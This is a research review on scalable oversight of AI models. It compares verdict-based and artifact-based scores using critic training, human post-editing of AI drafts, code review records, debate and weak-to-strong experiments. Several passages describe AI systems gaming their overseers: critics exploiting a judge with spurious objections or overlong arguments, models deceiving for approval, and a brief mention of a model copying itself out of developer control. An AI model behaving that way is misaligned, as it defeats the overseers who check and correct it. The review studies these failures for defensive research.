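*RealCritic* instead scores the corrected answer. Half of the solutions it presents are right and half are wrong, so a model that changed nothing would score 50 percent. GPT-4o averaged 55.1 percent over eight sets of questions when critiquing and correcting other models' solutions, and the reasoning model o1-mini averaged 65.6 percent. On a set of very hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 30.5 percent, much lower than if it had left every solution unchanged.

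In this method, the same model writes the critique and the correction, so it can ignore the given solution and solve the problem from scratch. Tang and colleagues adjusted the instructions and added a check to discourage this, but the score still depends on how well the model can solve the problems itself.

Giving the two jobs to different models makes the critic's contribution easier to see. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, kept a programming model fixed and trained only its critic, in two stages. In the first, the critic learned to imitate critiques whose writer had seen how each program fared on its tests. In the second, it earned a reward whenever the revised program passed. On CodeContests problems, the programming model got 7.9 percent right with no critic, and the critics compared as follows:

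| Critic | Verdict score (F1) | Programs correct after revision (%) | Wrong made right (%) | Right made wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61.2 | 8.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| After imitation | 68.6 | 8.4 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| After rewards for successful revision | 69.1 | 11.8 | 4.7 | 0.9 |

The first stage improved the verdicts but not the finished programs, because the critic helped fix more wrong programs but also led the programming model to break more correct ones. The second stage produced about 40 percent more correct programs but hardly changed the verdicts. A researcher who tracked only the verdicts or only the finished programs would therefore have missed the progress made in one of the stages.

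Critics still need to judge answers accurately. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained critics to help another model revise its answers to mathematics problems. When rewards depended only on the revised answer, the critics got better at judging either correct or incorrect answers and worse at judging the other kind. Depending on how the researchers defined the reward, a critic became too cautious and encouraged the other model to keep its answers, or too aggressive and persuaded it to change correct ones.

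They therefore trained the critic on verdicts first, then on revisions, while continuing to reward accurate verdicts. On competition mathematics, their larger critic's verdicts were right 85.2 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for one trained by Xie and colleagues' method. The revised answers were right 58.4 and 53.9 percent of the time, respectively, so better judging went with better repair. But on a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, two of the weaker critics were almost equally good judges, with 72.2 and 71.7 percent of their verdicts right, while their revised answers were right 57.9 and 65.0 percent of the time. The model had scored 63.4 percent with no critic, so the first critic made its answers worse and the second made them slightly better, a difference that could not be predicted from their verdict scores.

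*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) adds that a critique's value depends on who acts on it. An excellent critique can still call for a change the reviser can't make, and a good revision doesn't prove that the critique caused it. When one party judges and another edits, $r$ describes the pair, and a critic that works well with one model may need retraining for the next. *ReCrit* (2026) deals with part of the problem by rewarding the change from the first answer to the revised one instead of the correctness of the final answer alone. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) trains advisers for AI agents only on how the task turns out. It has no stage for verdicts, so an adviser could be very useful without anyone knowing how well it judges.

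### Which of these results hold for people?

The training results are about models only. None of these experiments trained one group of human reviewers to judge and another to repair, then compared them. Some of the models' difficulties clearly don't carry over to people. On simple puzzles, people can find mistakes that the models of 2023 could not. Tyen and colleagues had people without special expertise mark the first wrong step in most of the puzzle solutions, and these annotators agreed almost perfectly.

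Repair is harder in real software. In *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?*, Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues gave twelve professional engineers 27 real bugs from two established programs and asked them to locate the faulty statements, explain how the error came about and write a fix. Each engineer spent about 27 hours on the work. They started with a bug report and a failing test, so they didn't have to detect the bugs themselves. For most bugs, every fix they submitted passed the test, but some of the fixes were still wrong. These were incomplete, worked around the fault incorrectly, broke something else or treated only the symptom. People can evidently remove a symptom without repairing the fault, and such fixes would pass a test suite with too few tests.

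The nearest thing to a human experiment that scores both detection and correction is *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and Fu, 2024), in which two doctors and several models looked for errors in clinical notes and corrected them. The doctors did better than the models at both tasks. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) reports best correction scores of 0.774 for a doctor and 0.704 for a model. In an associated competition, one automated system flagged errors with 62.2 percent accuracy and another with 52.2 percent, yet their correction scores were nearly equal, at 0.787 and 0.781. These correction scores measure how closely a correction resembles a reference text, so a good correction in unusual words loses marks, and the scores can't meaningfully be subtracted from a detection rate.

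Models have since come close to the doctors at detecting errors. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill, 2026) reports that automatically improving GPT-5's instructions raised its accuracy on the same benchmark from 66.9 to 78.5 percent. That result doesn't establish that its corrections improved as much. *MedErrBench* (2026), a newer multilingual benchmark, scores detecting, locating and correcting errors separately, so it would show any such difference.

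A reviewer who can explain a flaw may not need to fix it herself. *CriticEval* (2024) had two language models revise answers using feedback from different sources. On tasks with objectively right answers, one model's correction score was 10.3 with its own feedback and 50.5 with human-annotated feedback. The other's rose from 5.3 to 42.3. Careful human feedback may well contain much of the correction, and both models are now old. Still, the size of the difference suggests that a reviewer whose $r$ is low when she edits alone could have a much higher $r$ when she gives her explanation to a capable model. If an experiment lets her do this and grades only the finished text, her score will reflect the model's skill at repair as well as her own skill at finding the flaw.

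## What do studies of people editing AI drafts at work add?

Many translators, doctors and programmers now correct AI drafts as part of their job. Employers care mainly about the finished text or program, so studies of this work often score the finished product and rarely score the editors' verdicts. A few studies, though, record what editors did with each error, which gives a rough idea of how many errors they noticed and how well they fixed them.

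### Losses on decisions, gains on creation

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. To compare outcomes on different scales, the researchers used Hedges' $g$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

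Human-AI teams did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better ($g = -0.23$). The loss came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options ($g = -0.27$). On creation tasks, in which they produced open-ended content, teams did slightly better than either alone ($g = 0.19$). That gain is based on only 34 results and isn't significantly different from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is significant.

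The toy model predicts a result like this, because false alarms do more harm on two-option questions than in free-form work. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that creative work mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI system can fill in. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the system each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two decisions.

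The resemblance to the split between verdicts and artifacts is only suggestive. The meta-analysis pools measures of how well people, AI systems and teams performed the task, so all of its figures are closer to artifact scores than to verdict scores. On the creation tasks, people could have judged the drafts well or badly and still produced the same finished work.

The relative ability of people and the AI system is a serious rival explanation. Teams beat the better party by 0.46 when people were stronger than the AI system, and fell short of it by 0.54 when the system was stronger. In one set of experiments that the review describes, an AI system was 73 percent accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. People alone scored 55 percent on the reviews and 81 percent on the birds, and the teams scored 69 and 90 percent. Both are decision tasks, yet the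 teams did worse than the AI alone on the reviews and better than people alone on the birds. If researchers happened to choose creation tasks on which people were stronger relative to the AI, the overall pattern could appear even if editing played no part in it.

A much larger update makes this explanation more plausible. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. The update covers only generative AI, while most of the systems in the 2024 review were older kinds. Teams of people and AI again did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$) and worse than whichever of the two did better alone ($g = -0.35$). The AI systems did much better than people on decision tasks and about as well as people on creation tasks. The new figure of $-0.35$ gives little sign that the losses are fading. That had seemed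 possible because, as *Confirmation bias* pointed out, the 2024 review found no overall loss or gain in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone.

Only 171 of the 1,955 results include a score for the AI system alone. The rest can show that people do better with AI than without it, but not whether they improve on what the AI would have produced alone.

### Errors planted in translations

Planting errors in a draft gives researchers a reference for each flaw, as with the bugs that contractors inserted for CriticGPT. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) did this in *QE4PE*, using machine translations of social media posts and biomedical abstracts. They hid 13 critical errors in the translation, such as a missing negation, swapped numbers or a corrupted acronym. Twenty-four professional translators, half working from English into Italian and half into Dutch, each corrected the translation of about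 8,700 English words.

Six translators saw the text without highlights. The others saw highlights on words that might be wrong, based on one of three sources: changes other professionals made to the same text, a model trained to detect translation errors, or signs of uncertainty in the translation system.

| Source of highlights | Planted errors highlighted (%) | Planted errors edited (%) | Planted errors left (%) |
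|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44 | 56 |
| Other professionals' changes | 65 | 63 | 37 |
| Trained error detector | 62 | 60 | 40 |
| Translation system's uncertainty | 100 | 60 | 40 |

Without highlights, professionals who knew their job was to correct the text left more than half of the critical errors in it. None of the six changed any of the three corrupted acronyms in one document, and only one fixed a pair of swapped numbers. Highlights helped, but translators who saw the uncertainty highlights still left 40 percent of the planted errors, even though those highlights covered every one in both languages.

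The likely reason is that these highlights also covered 16 percent of the other text in Italian and 20 percent in Dutch. Several translators complained that highlighted words often weren't mistakes, and some stopped relying on the highlights. Relying on them too much could also do harm. The trained detector did not highlight one planted addition that was not in the English. All six translators without highlights fixed it, but only three of the six with the detector did. With so few people, this could easily be chance.

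Sarti and colleagues count an error as detected if the translator edited it, so their figures fall somewhere between the rate at which translators noticed errors and the rate at which they fixed them. This is reasonable for a wrong number, because noticing it and fixing it are nearly one step. But a translator who doubted an acronym and left it alone would count as having missed it, and one who changed the sentence only for style might count as having caught it.

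They also had other translators mark every error in a random sample of the finished segments. The results for Italian show how poorly the amount of editing can track its quality:

| Italian text | Characters changed (%) | Major errors | Minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited machine translation | – | 55 | 95 |
| Edited without highlights | 5 | 19 | 79 |
| With other professionals' changes highlighted | 12 | 6 | 38 |
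| With the trained detector | 16 | 28 | 71 |
| With the system's uncertainty highlighted | 13 | 42 | 77 |

Translators without highlights changed the least, yet their texts contained fewer major errors than those of the two groups with automatic highlights, who had corrected more of the planted errors. Each group had only three translators per language, so individual differences could explain this, and in Dutch the group with uncertainty highlights had the fewest major errors. Still, it would be risky to judge the quality of a whole text by how many planted errors an editor caught. In Dutch, the texts edited with the trained detector contained 134 errors, the same number as the unedited translation, although fewer were major. The total for the edited texts includes both errors the translators left and any they introduced.

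### What editors fix, miss and spoil

A smaller study of naturally occurring mistakes separates old errors from new ones. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, took English abstracts of papers on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, and translated them into French with three commercial systems. Sixteen researchers in that field corrected the translations, and so did four people with a background in translation or linguistics. For 24 translations that both groups had edited, the study's authors classified what happened to each passage:

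| What happened | Field experts | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong passage, corrected | 255 | 194 |
| Wrong passage, changed but still wrong | 30 | 33 |
| Wrong passage, left alone | 68 | 131 |
| Right passage, changed to another right version | 99 | 49 |
| Right passage, changed and made wrong | 33 | 26 |

These counts are enough to estimate most of the quantities in the toy model if we treat every change as a flag. The experts changed 81 percent of the wrong passages, and 89 percent of those changes worked. The translators changed 63 percent, and 85 percent of their changes worked. So the two groups were about equally good at repairing the passages they changed, and most of the difference in their finished texts came from which errors they noticed. The experts' texts scored 87 points out of 100, against 78 for the translators' and 62 for the unedited translations, but these artifact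 scores alone would not have explained why the experts' texts were better.

The table also gives an estimate of $b$, the chance that changing a right passage spoils it. The experts spoiled 25 percent of the right passages they changed, and the translators 35 percent. A needless edit was therefore much less likely to do harm than on a two-option question, where changing a right answer always makes it wrong. Even so, a quarter of the errors in the experts' finished texts were ones they had introduced.

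The false-alarm rate is unknown because nobody counted the correct passages that editors left alone, and edits made out of taste would have inflated it anyway. The researchers also encouraged the experts to edit translations of their own papers, which gave them an unusual advantage. An author knows exactly what the translation should mean, which is nearly the opposite of the overseer's position in sandwiching.

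Minder and colleagues also measured edit distance, the number of changes needed to get from the draft to the final version. Across all 337 edited abstracts, the experts' average edit rates ranged from 13.8 to 24.4 depending on the translation system, and the translators' from 7.1 to 10.6. Minder and colleagues suggest two explanations for the translators' lighter editing: they may have followed the professional rule of making only necessary changes, or they may have lacked the specialised knowledge to see the errors. The edit rates are consistent with both explanations, but the passage counts favour the second, because the translators left nearly twice as many wrong passages as the experts.

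Among the Italian translators in the other study, those who edited least were not the worst. A short edit distance can come from a good draft, an inattentive editor, or an efficient one who fixes exactly what is wrong. Edit distance also doesn't reflect how important each change is. Correcting 30 percent to 13 percent in the medical summary takes a couple of keystrokes, while an editor could reword every sentence around the 30 and leave the error in place. Edit distance is a reasonable measure of how much work a draft caused, but it can measure an editor's judgment only when someone has checked which changes were needed.

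### Draft reports and replies in medicine

In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, a pilot study by Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), one qualified radiologist and two residents wrote reports on 20 chest scans. For some scans, they started from the usual template, which describes a normal chest. For others, they edited a draft that GPT-4 had prepared from the original report. In half of the cases, the researchers had GPT-4 introduce one to three errors, such as a false or missing finding.

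An independent radiologist then checked the signed reports for clinically significant errors and found 0.27 per report with the drafts (about 8 in 30 reports) and 0.38 with the template (about 11 in 29). The difference is not statistically significant. The median time per report fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with the drafts. Four of the seven authors work part-time for a company that sells radiology AI.

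This is encouraging about the finished reports, but it doesn't show how many of the planted errors the readers caught. The unedited drafts must have averaged between 0.5 and 1.5 errors, so the readers probably removed a good many. But some planted errors may not have been clinically significant, and some of the eight that remained may have been the readers' own. The drafts also contained correct findings from the original reports, which a reader starting from a template had to find herself. A reader could have let several planted errors through and still done as well as with the template, because the draft included other findings she would have missed.

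False and missing findings also need different kinds of checking. The reporting software highlighted every abnormality in a draft, real or not, which drew the reader's attention to false findings, but it couldn't highlight findings the draft had left out. *For the record*, a review of systems that draft notes from recorded consultations, reports that clinically important errors survive editing even in simulations, and that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the clinician has to recognise what is absent. If a hit rate combines both kinds of error, a reviewer could score well while missing most omissions.

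Studies of AI-drafted replies to patients mostly measure whether clinicians use the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts. In real-world pilots, few clinicians took up the drafts, and nearly all drafts needed editing before sending. The common measures were edit distance and message length. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), records from a large New York health system show that 75 health professionals used 19.4 percent of the drafts. Use rose from 12 to 20 percent after changes to the model's instructions.

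A draft may go unused without having been rejected, because the New York system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80 percent that nobody answered. The rise from 12 to 20 percent isn't evidence that the clinicians' judgment got better or worse, because the drafts had changed.

Even when every rejection is deliberate, an acceptance rate isn't a verdict score, because it has no reference. In the notation of the toy model, an overseer accepts the sound outputs she doesn't flag and the flawed ones she misses:

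$$\text{acceptance rate} = p(1-f) + (1-p)(1-h)$$

Suppose 80 percent of the drafts are sound. A careful clinician who rejects 90 percent of the flawed drafts ($h = 0.9$) and 2.5 percent of the sound ones ($f = 0.025$) accepts 80 percent of all drafts, and 96 percent of her verdicts are right. A colleague who discards one draft in five at random also accepts 80 percent, so a manager who sees only the acceptance rate can't tell them apart, even though only 68 percent of the colleague's verdicts are right.

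Using acceptance as a target can make matters worse. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) point out that when AI models grade clinical text, a team that tries many prompts and keeps the one with the highest grades is selecting for whatever the grader overlooks. Their example is a note that omits the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. The same argument applies to a team that keeps whichever prompt gets the most drafts past busy clinicians. If clinicians rarely notice missing instructions, the acceptance rate won't favor a prompt that includes them.

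### Code that gets merged and stays merged

Software companies keep detailed records of what happens to work after someone approves it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) that each engineer gets merged into the company's code. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and by then the company was labelling about 90 percent of them as AI-authored. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly.

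The review records suggest that human reviewers did not keep up with the extra code. The number of pull requests tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Approvals without comment stayed at around half of all pull requests. The share checked by an AI reviewer rose from about 19 to 84 percent, and late in the period the company began approving some changes automatically.

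The proportion of pull requests that developers eventually merged changed much less, from 91 to 85 percent. This acceptance rate has the same weakness as the clinicians' use of drafts. It also no longer measures human acceptance alone, since by the end nearly a third of pull requests had no human review. As He and colleagues put it, the merge rate means little "once review becomes lenient or automated".

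Human attention to code seems to be falling elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports on the code repositories of 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed pull requests with detectable AI use less often than other pull requests, typically by about 8 percentage points. By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 percent of its early-2024 level for these pull requests, and to 46 percent for the rest. Reviewers therefore leave less of a record of what they noticed. They aren't necessarily catching fewer errors, since the code might need fewer comments.

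The company's records contain some indirect evidence about repair. After the goal was announced, AI-authored pull requests took about 20 percent longer to get from first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. They also drew about 9 percent more human comments but did not go through more rounds of review. He et al. interpret this as a sign that reviewers engaged more, rather than that authors did more rework. It might also reflect queues, or complexity that size doesn't capture. None of these measures shows how much of the code someone had to rewrite before it was good enough.

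Reversion happens after the reviewer has finished, so it seems a more independent check than merging. But a faulty change gets reverted only if the team notices the fault, traces it to that change, and decides to undo the change instead of patching it. Each of these steps can fail or take months. Reversion also doesn't measure false alarms, since nobody can revert a sound change that a reviewer blocked. And a lower reversion rate may only mean that the model now writes better code, in which case reviewers could be approving everything.

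He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer was making 1.4 times as many reverts as before and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall, so the share of reverts fell even though developers were undoing more changes. Pull requests that fixed bugs grew faster than the total, to 2.6 times as many as before. Some of these may be late repairs of faults that reviewers missed in AI-written code, while others may fix old bugs that developers finally had time for. The researchers had no data to separate the two.

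The researchers did check whether developers who merged an AI-authored change were especially likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within one or two weeks. The developers were no more likely to do that than to open a pull request for a new feature. The researchers call this result only suggestive because they had no records of which files each change touched. They think the evidence as a whole counts against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out problems that emerge more slowly, such as code that is hard to maintain.

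## Which score shows progress in scalable oversight?

Researchers on scalable oversight want to know whether a way of supervising a model will keep working once the model is better at the task than anyone who could check it. A score that shows progress should therefore rise when the oversight improves and stay the same when only the model improves. Neither the artifact score nor the verdict score does this in general, and which comes closer depends on what the overseer's work is for.

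### The case for grading the finished work

People use AI systems to get good work. A procedure that lets someone who can't program get working software is immediately useful, regardless of what they noticed along the way. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra wanted sandwiching projects to produce models of real value, partly because she suspected that a task nobody cares about would not pose a hard enough problem.

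Bowman and colleagues, who used a fixed model, argued that the team's outputs might also serve as training data, given enough interactions and a large enough model. Partly for that reason, they regard success with a fixed model as nearly as strong a result as success in the full design, but they didn't train a model on the outputs.

The team's outputs can be good for reasons that have little to do with oversight. The artifact score rises when developers supply a better model, when the overseer already knows some of the answers, and when she defers to a model that is usually right. Her prior knowledge and deference may explain much of the 2022 gain on exam questions, and deference may also explain much of the gain in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

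Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe an extreme case of deference, a hypothetical protocol called OpenTrust in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90 percent of the time. A judge who always believed it would score higher than most weak judges who evaluated the answers themselves, but would provide no oversight. They use the example to argue against judge accuracy as a measure, but on two-option questions the artifact score equals judge accuracy, so the same objection applies to it.

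As models improve, a reviewer may also become unable to write a better version of their output while she can still often tell a good version from a bad one. Her artifact score would then fall towards the model-alone baseline, like the good checker's score in the toy model. Readers might conclude that oversight had stopped working when she had only lost the ability to improve the work herself.

She could instead leave the repair to the model. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model writes critiques and a stronger one uses them to revise its own output. The weak model only has to point towards a useful change, without solving the task or judging it fully. The revisions improved results on reasoning and alignment benchmarks, provided the critiques were good enough. This could keep the artifact score rising for longer, but the score would depend even more on the stronger model's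 skill.

### The case for grading verdicts

In RLHF, the overseer's verdicts determine the reward and any edits she might have made have no effect, so the verdict score measures what enters the training process. Supporters of this score can also hope that checking work will stay easier than producing it. Cotra thought it usually easier to recognise a good outcome than to bring one about, especially after some time has passed. But she noted that AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, probably makes moves that the best human players couldn't reliably recognise as good. The rules of Go determine who has won, so its developers didn't need human players to judge the moves, but nothing comparable settles whether health advice was good.

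As in the toy model, an overseer's raw accuracy depends on how often the model is right. Elasky and colleagues avoided this measure because an overseer can score well by giving the same verdict every time. They used macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for right answers and for wrong answers. If a model is right 90 percent of the time, an overseer who accepts everything has an accuracy of 0.90 but a macro-F1 of only 0.47.

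Macro-F1 still depends on the share of the model's outputs that are sound. An overseer with $h = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$ scores 0.90 when 60 percent of the outputs are sound but 0.79 when 90 percent are, because half of her flags are then false alarms. A research group tracking macro-F1 across several generations of models could report a decline in oversight when only the models had changed. The two rates are safer to track, though they too can change when the model's errors become harder to see.

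The two kinds of wrong verdict also harm training differently. Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. This seems right for scattered mistakes. But if an overseer consistently rejects correct solutions that she finds hard to follow, training will steer the model away from them, and those may be the solutions where the model knows more than she does.

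A larger difficulty is that good verdicts on a fixed set of outputs don't guarantee a good model after training. The evidence comes mostly from reward models, which developers often compare by how often they rank the best of several answers first. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced language models that performed about equally well, so the benchmark was useful mainly for spotting poor reward models. Even top-scoring reward models often failed to help when they were built from a different starting model than the language model being trained. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three other studies in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce stronger language models.

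Training can also undo a judge's accuracy, as it did in the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues. Debate prevented this only after the researchers limited the length of the critic's arguments. In early runs without a limit, the critic made increasingly long arguments and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. A test on a fixed set of short critiques could easily have missed that weakness.

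The opposite can also happen. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, yet the model's solutions became more accurate. Someone tracking only the verdicts would have seen a failure.

Finally, a verdict doesn't supply the correct work. If a model never produces a sound proof, an overseer who correctly rejects every attempt gives it the same reward each time, so the model has nothing to learn from. Somebody has to show it a better proof, or at least explain what is missing.

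### Whether honesty pays

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a measure that an overseer can't raise by deferring. For each question, they run the protocol once with a model arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. Each time, they record the probability that the judge gives to the answer the model argued for. The agent score difference is

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

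If the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms of the two probabilities is about 0.29. The probabilities needn't add up to 1, since they come from separate runs. Under OpenTrust the judge believes everything, so both probabilities are 1 and the score is zero, however often the model chooses the truth.

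Reporting the agent score difference is close to reporting the two rates of the toy model. An overseer who can only accept or reject accepts sound outputs at the rate $1-f$ and flawed ones at the rate $1-h$. The agent score difference compares her responses to truth and falsehood, and it does not depend on $p$, the share of sound outputs. The comparison matters because a model trained for approval gains from honesty only if the overseer rewards honesty more than deception.

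They tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o mini as the judge and several stronger models arguing. They used a variant of the formula that avoids infinite values and runs from −2 to 2:

| What the judge could do | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Answer without help | 1.24 |
| Read one argument | 1.23 |
| Question a model arguing one side (consultancy) | 0.28 to 0.37 |
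| Read a debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

In the first row, a model can earn approval only by arguing for what the judge already believes. The second row is a simple imitation of RLHF, and it gave the model no more reason to be honest than the first did. Debate did best, but its lead over no help is small for an experiment with 100 questions and one judge.

The low figures for consultancy are more striking, because Bowman and colleagues' participants also questioned a model, in roughly the same way, and got good results. But nobody had told their assistant to argue for a wrong answer. A procedure can thus improve a team's answers when the model is merely unreliable and still be a poor way to reward honesty. People may be harder to mislead than GPT-4o mini was, so the comparison is only a reason for caution.

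Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that this measure has a weakness too. They instruct a model to lie, and have to assume that it lies about as well as a model that deceives without being told to. But training could teach a model lies that no prompt would elicit. The researchers also suggest looking at the worst cases and not just the average, since a single piece of vulnerable code that the judge misses could let a model copy itself out of its developer's control.

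### What the overseer's work is for

When developers use verdicts as rewards, the hit and false-alarm rates are the right scores, as long as they are measured on the outputs the model is producing at that stage of training. The artifact score is nearly irrelevant here, and the toy model's expert who rewrites every draft would be no use.

Developers can also train a model to imitate the finished texts. Its training data then consist of the artifacts, so the artifact score seems the obvious choice. But they could use the same overseer differently, by throwing away whatever she flags and training only on what she accepts. The share of sound texts among those is

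$$\frac{p(1-f)}{p(1-f) + (1-p)(1-h)}$$

Three overseers from the toy model, each working with outputs of which 60 percent are sound, show how much this matters:

| Overseer | Sound after editing (%) | Sound among accepted drafts (%) | Drafts accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good checker, poor at repair | 63 | 93 | 58 |
| Poor checker, good at repair | 63 | 60 | 90 |
| Expert who rewrites everything | 86 | – | 0 |

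The texts edited by the good checker and the poor checker are the worst examples available. But if the good checker only sorts the drafts, she supplies better examples than the expert does. An experiment that graded only edited texts would have ranked her last.

Sorting has drawbacks that these percentages don't measure. The drafts the overseer keeps come mostly from tasks the model already does well, so they teach it little about the tasks on which it fails. Rewriting covers those tasks, but the examples are only as good as the person writing can make them. Cotra doubted that human demonstrations alone would be enough where a model could do better than people can demonstrate. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* tests an intermediate approach, in which the researchers select the better critiques and train the strong model to reproduce the behaviour that those critiques brought about. The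 model's results on tests of instruction-following and graduate-level science improved during training. Flaws the overseer can't see remain in the training data whether she sorts or rewrites.

The third use is reviewing work that somebody needs now, such as a report due today, with no training to follow. The best measure here is the artifact score, compared with the score the model's work would have received without the overseer. It doesn't matter much whether she improved the report by diagnosing its faults or by rewriting it from memory.

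The overseer's verdicts matter again if she may refuse to deliver work. In the table, the good checker would release flawed work 37 percent of the time if she edited and released everything, but only 7 percent of the time if she released just what she had accepted. However, 42 percent of requests would then go unanswered. That would be absurd for a recipe website, but it might be well justified for software that controls a power station. Where some flaws are disastrous, an average over all outputs is the wrong summary of either score, and the hit rate on serious flaws deserves a separate figure.

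### Training a model and grading that

When researchers use the overseer's work to train a model, they can grade that model directly. In sandwiching as first proposed, non-experts train one copy of a model with the oversight method under test, experts train another, and the experts compare the two. If the first copy is about as good as the second, the method has made up for the non-experts' lack of expertise, at least on this task.

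This comparison captures things that both other scores miss. If the non-experts have a blind spot, the model has had ample opportunity to exploit it, and the experts can see the result. Researchers also don't have to decide in advance how much a false alarm matters compared with a missed flaw, because both kinds of error have already affected how well the trained model behaves. Bowman and colleagues' full design also requires researchers to establish how often a method fails and how much harm the failures are likely to do.

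The comparison can still make a method look better than it is. Some models need so little feedback that almost any supervision will bring them up to standard, and the non-experts would then get credit for what the model already knew. To check for this, researchers can have non-experts train a third copy without the special method. If it does as well as the first copy, the method has added nothing.

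That makes three training runs with people in the loop, and each may need repeating, because reinforcement learning gives somewhat different results each time. Kenton and colleagues combined groups of experiments to estimate a difference of about two percentage points between debate and ordinary training. Both groups of people would also have to keep judging new outputs throughout training, because, as Elasky and colleagues point out, labels collected in advance fit the model less and less well as training changes it. Just setting up a large enough experiment with human annotators usually takes several weeks.

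The experts are the most expensive part because they have to supervise a whole training run here, as well as assess a fixed sample as they would in a verdict experiment. Some of this cost is a one-off, since the expert-trained model can serve as the standard for every method researchers try on the same starting model and task. The non-experts, however, have to start again each time researchers revise the method. McAleese and colleagues decided against the corresponding experiment with their code critic, which is understandable given these costs.

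### How much of the gap a weak supervisor closes

Researchers can run a cheaper version with models in place of people. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model on these labels, and another copy of the larger model on correct answers to show what it could do at best. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) and other later work follow the same steps. The main result is the performance gap recovered:

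$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model with weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

If the weak model scores 60 percent, and the strong model scores 75 percent when trained on the weak model's labels and 90 percent when trained on correct ones, the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means that the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it did as well with the supervisor's labels as with correct ones.

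Burns and colleagues found that GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on standard language tasks when supervised by a GPT-2-level model. It recovered nearly 80 percent when the training also encouraged it to trust its own confident predictions. It did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task on which RLHF depends, and the researchers concluded that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

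A strong model can therefore outperform the supervisor whose labels it learned from. Burns and colleagues explain that the model already has much of the relevant knowledge, and the labels only need to bring it out. This helps training, but it means that a good trained model doesn't prove that the supervisor's verdicts were good. They also warn that their setting may be too easy, because future models may be better at imitating human mistakes than GPT-4 was at imitating a small model's. GPT-4 had also been trained on plenty of human-level work before the experiment, whereas no model will have been trained on superhuman work.

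Most oversight methods aim to improve the supervisor, but a better supervisor leaves a smaller gap to recover, so the PGR can fall even when the trained model improves. Suppose assistance raises the weak model in the example from 60 to 80 percent and the strong model it trains from 75 to 84. The PGR then falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Researchers comparing oversight methods should therefore keep the lower reference point fixed or report the trained models' scores themselves.

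Kenton and colleagues did use a common reference point. A model trained on a judge's unaided approval peaked at 72.6 percent, and one trained with an automatic answer checker reached 77.3. Debate reached 74.7, closing about 45 percent of the gap. This figure can't be compared with Burns and colleagues' results, whose zero point is the supervisor rather than another trained model. Kenton and colleagues thought it more important that debate's accuracy held up as training continued. Without correct answers to test against, developers can't tell when a model has passed its peak, so a method that peaks high and then collapses would be of little use.

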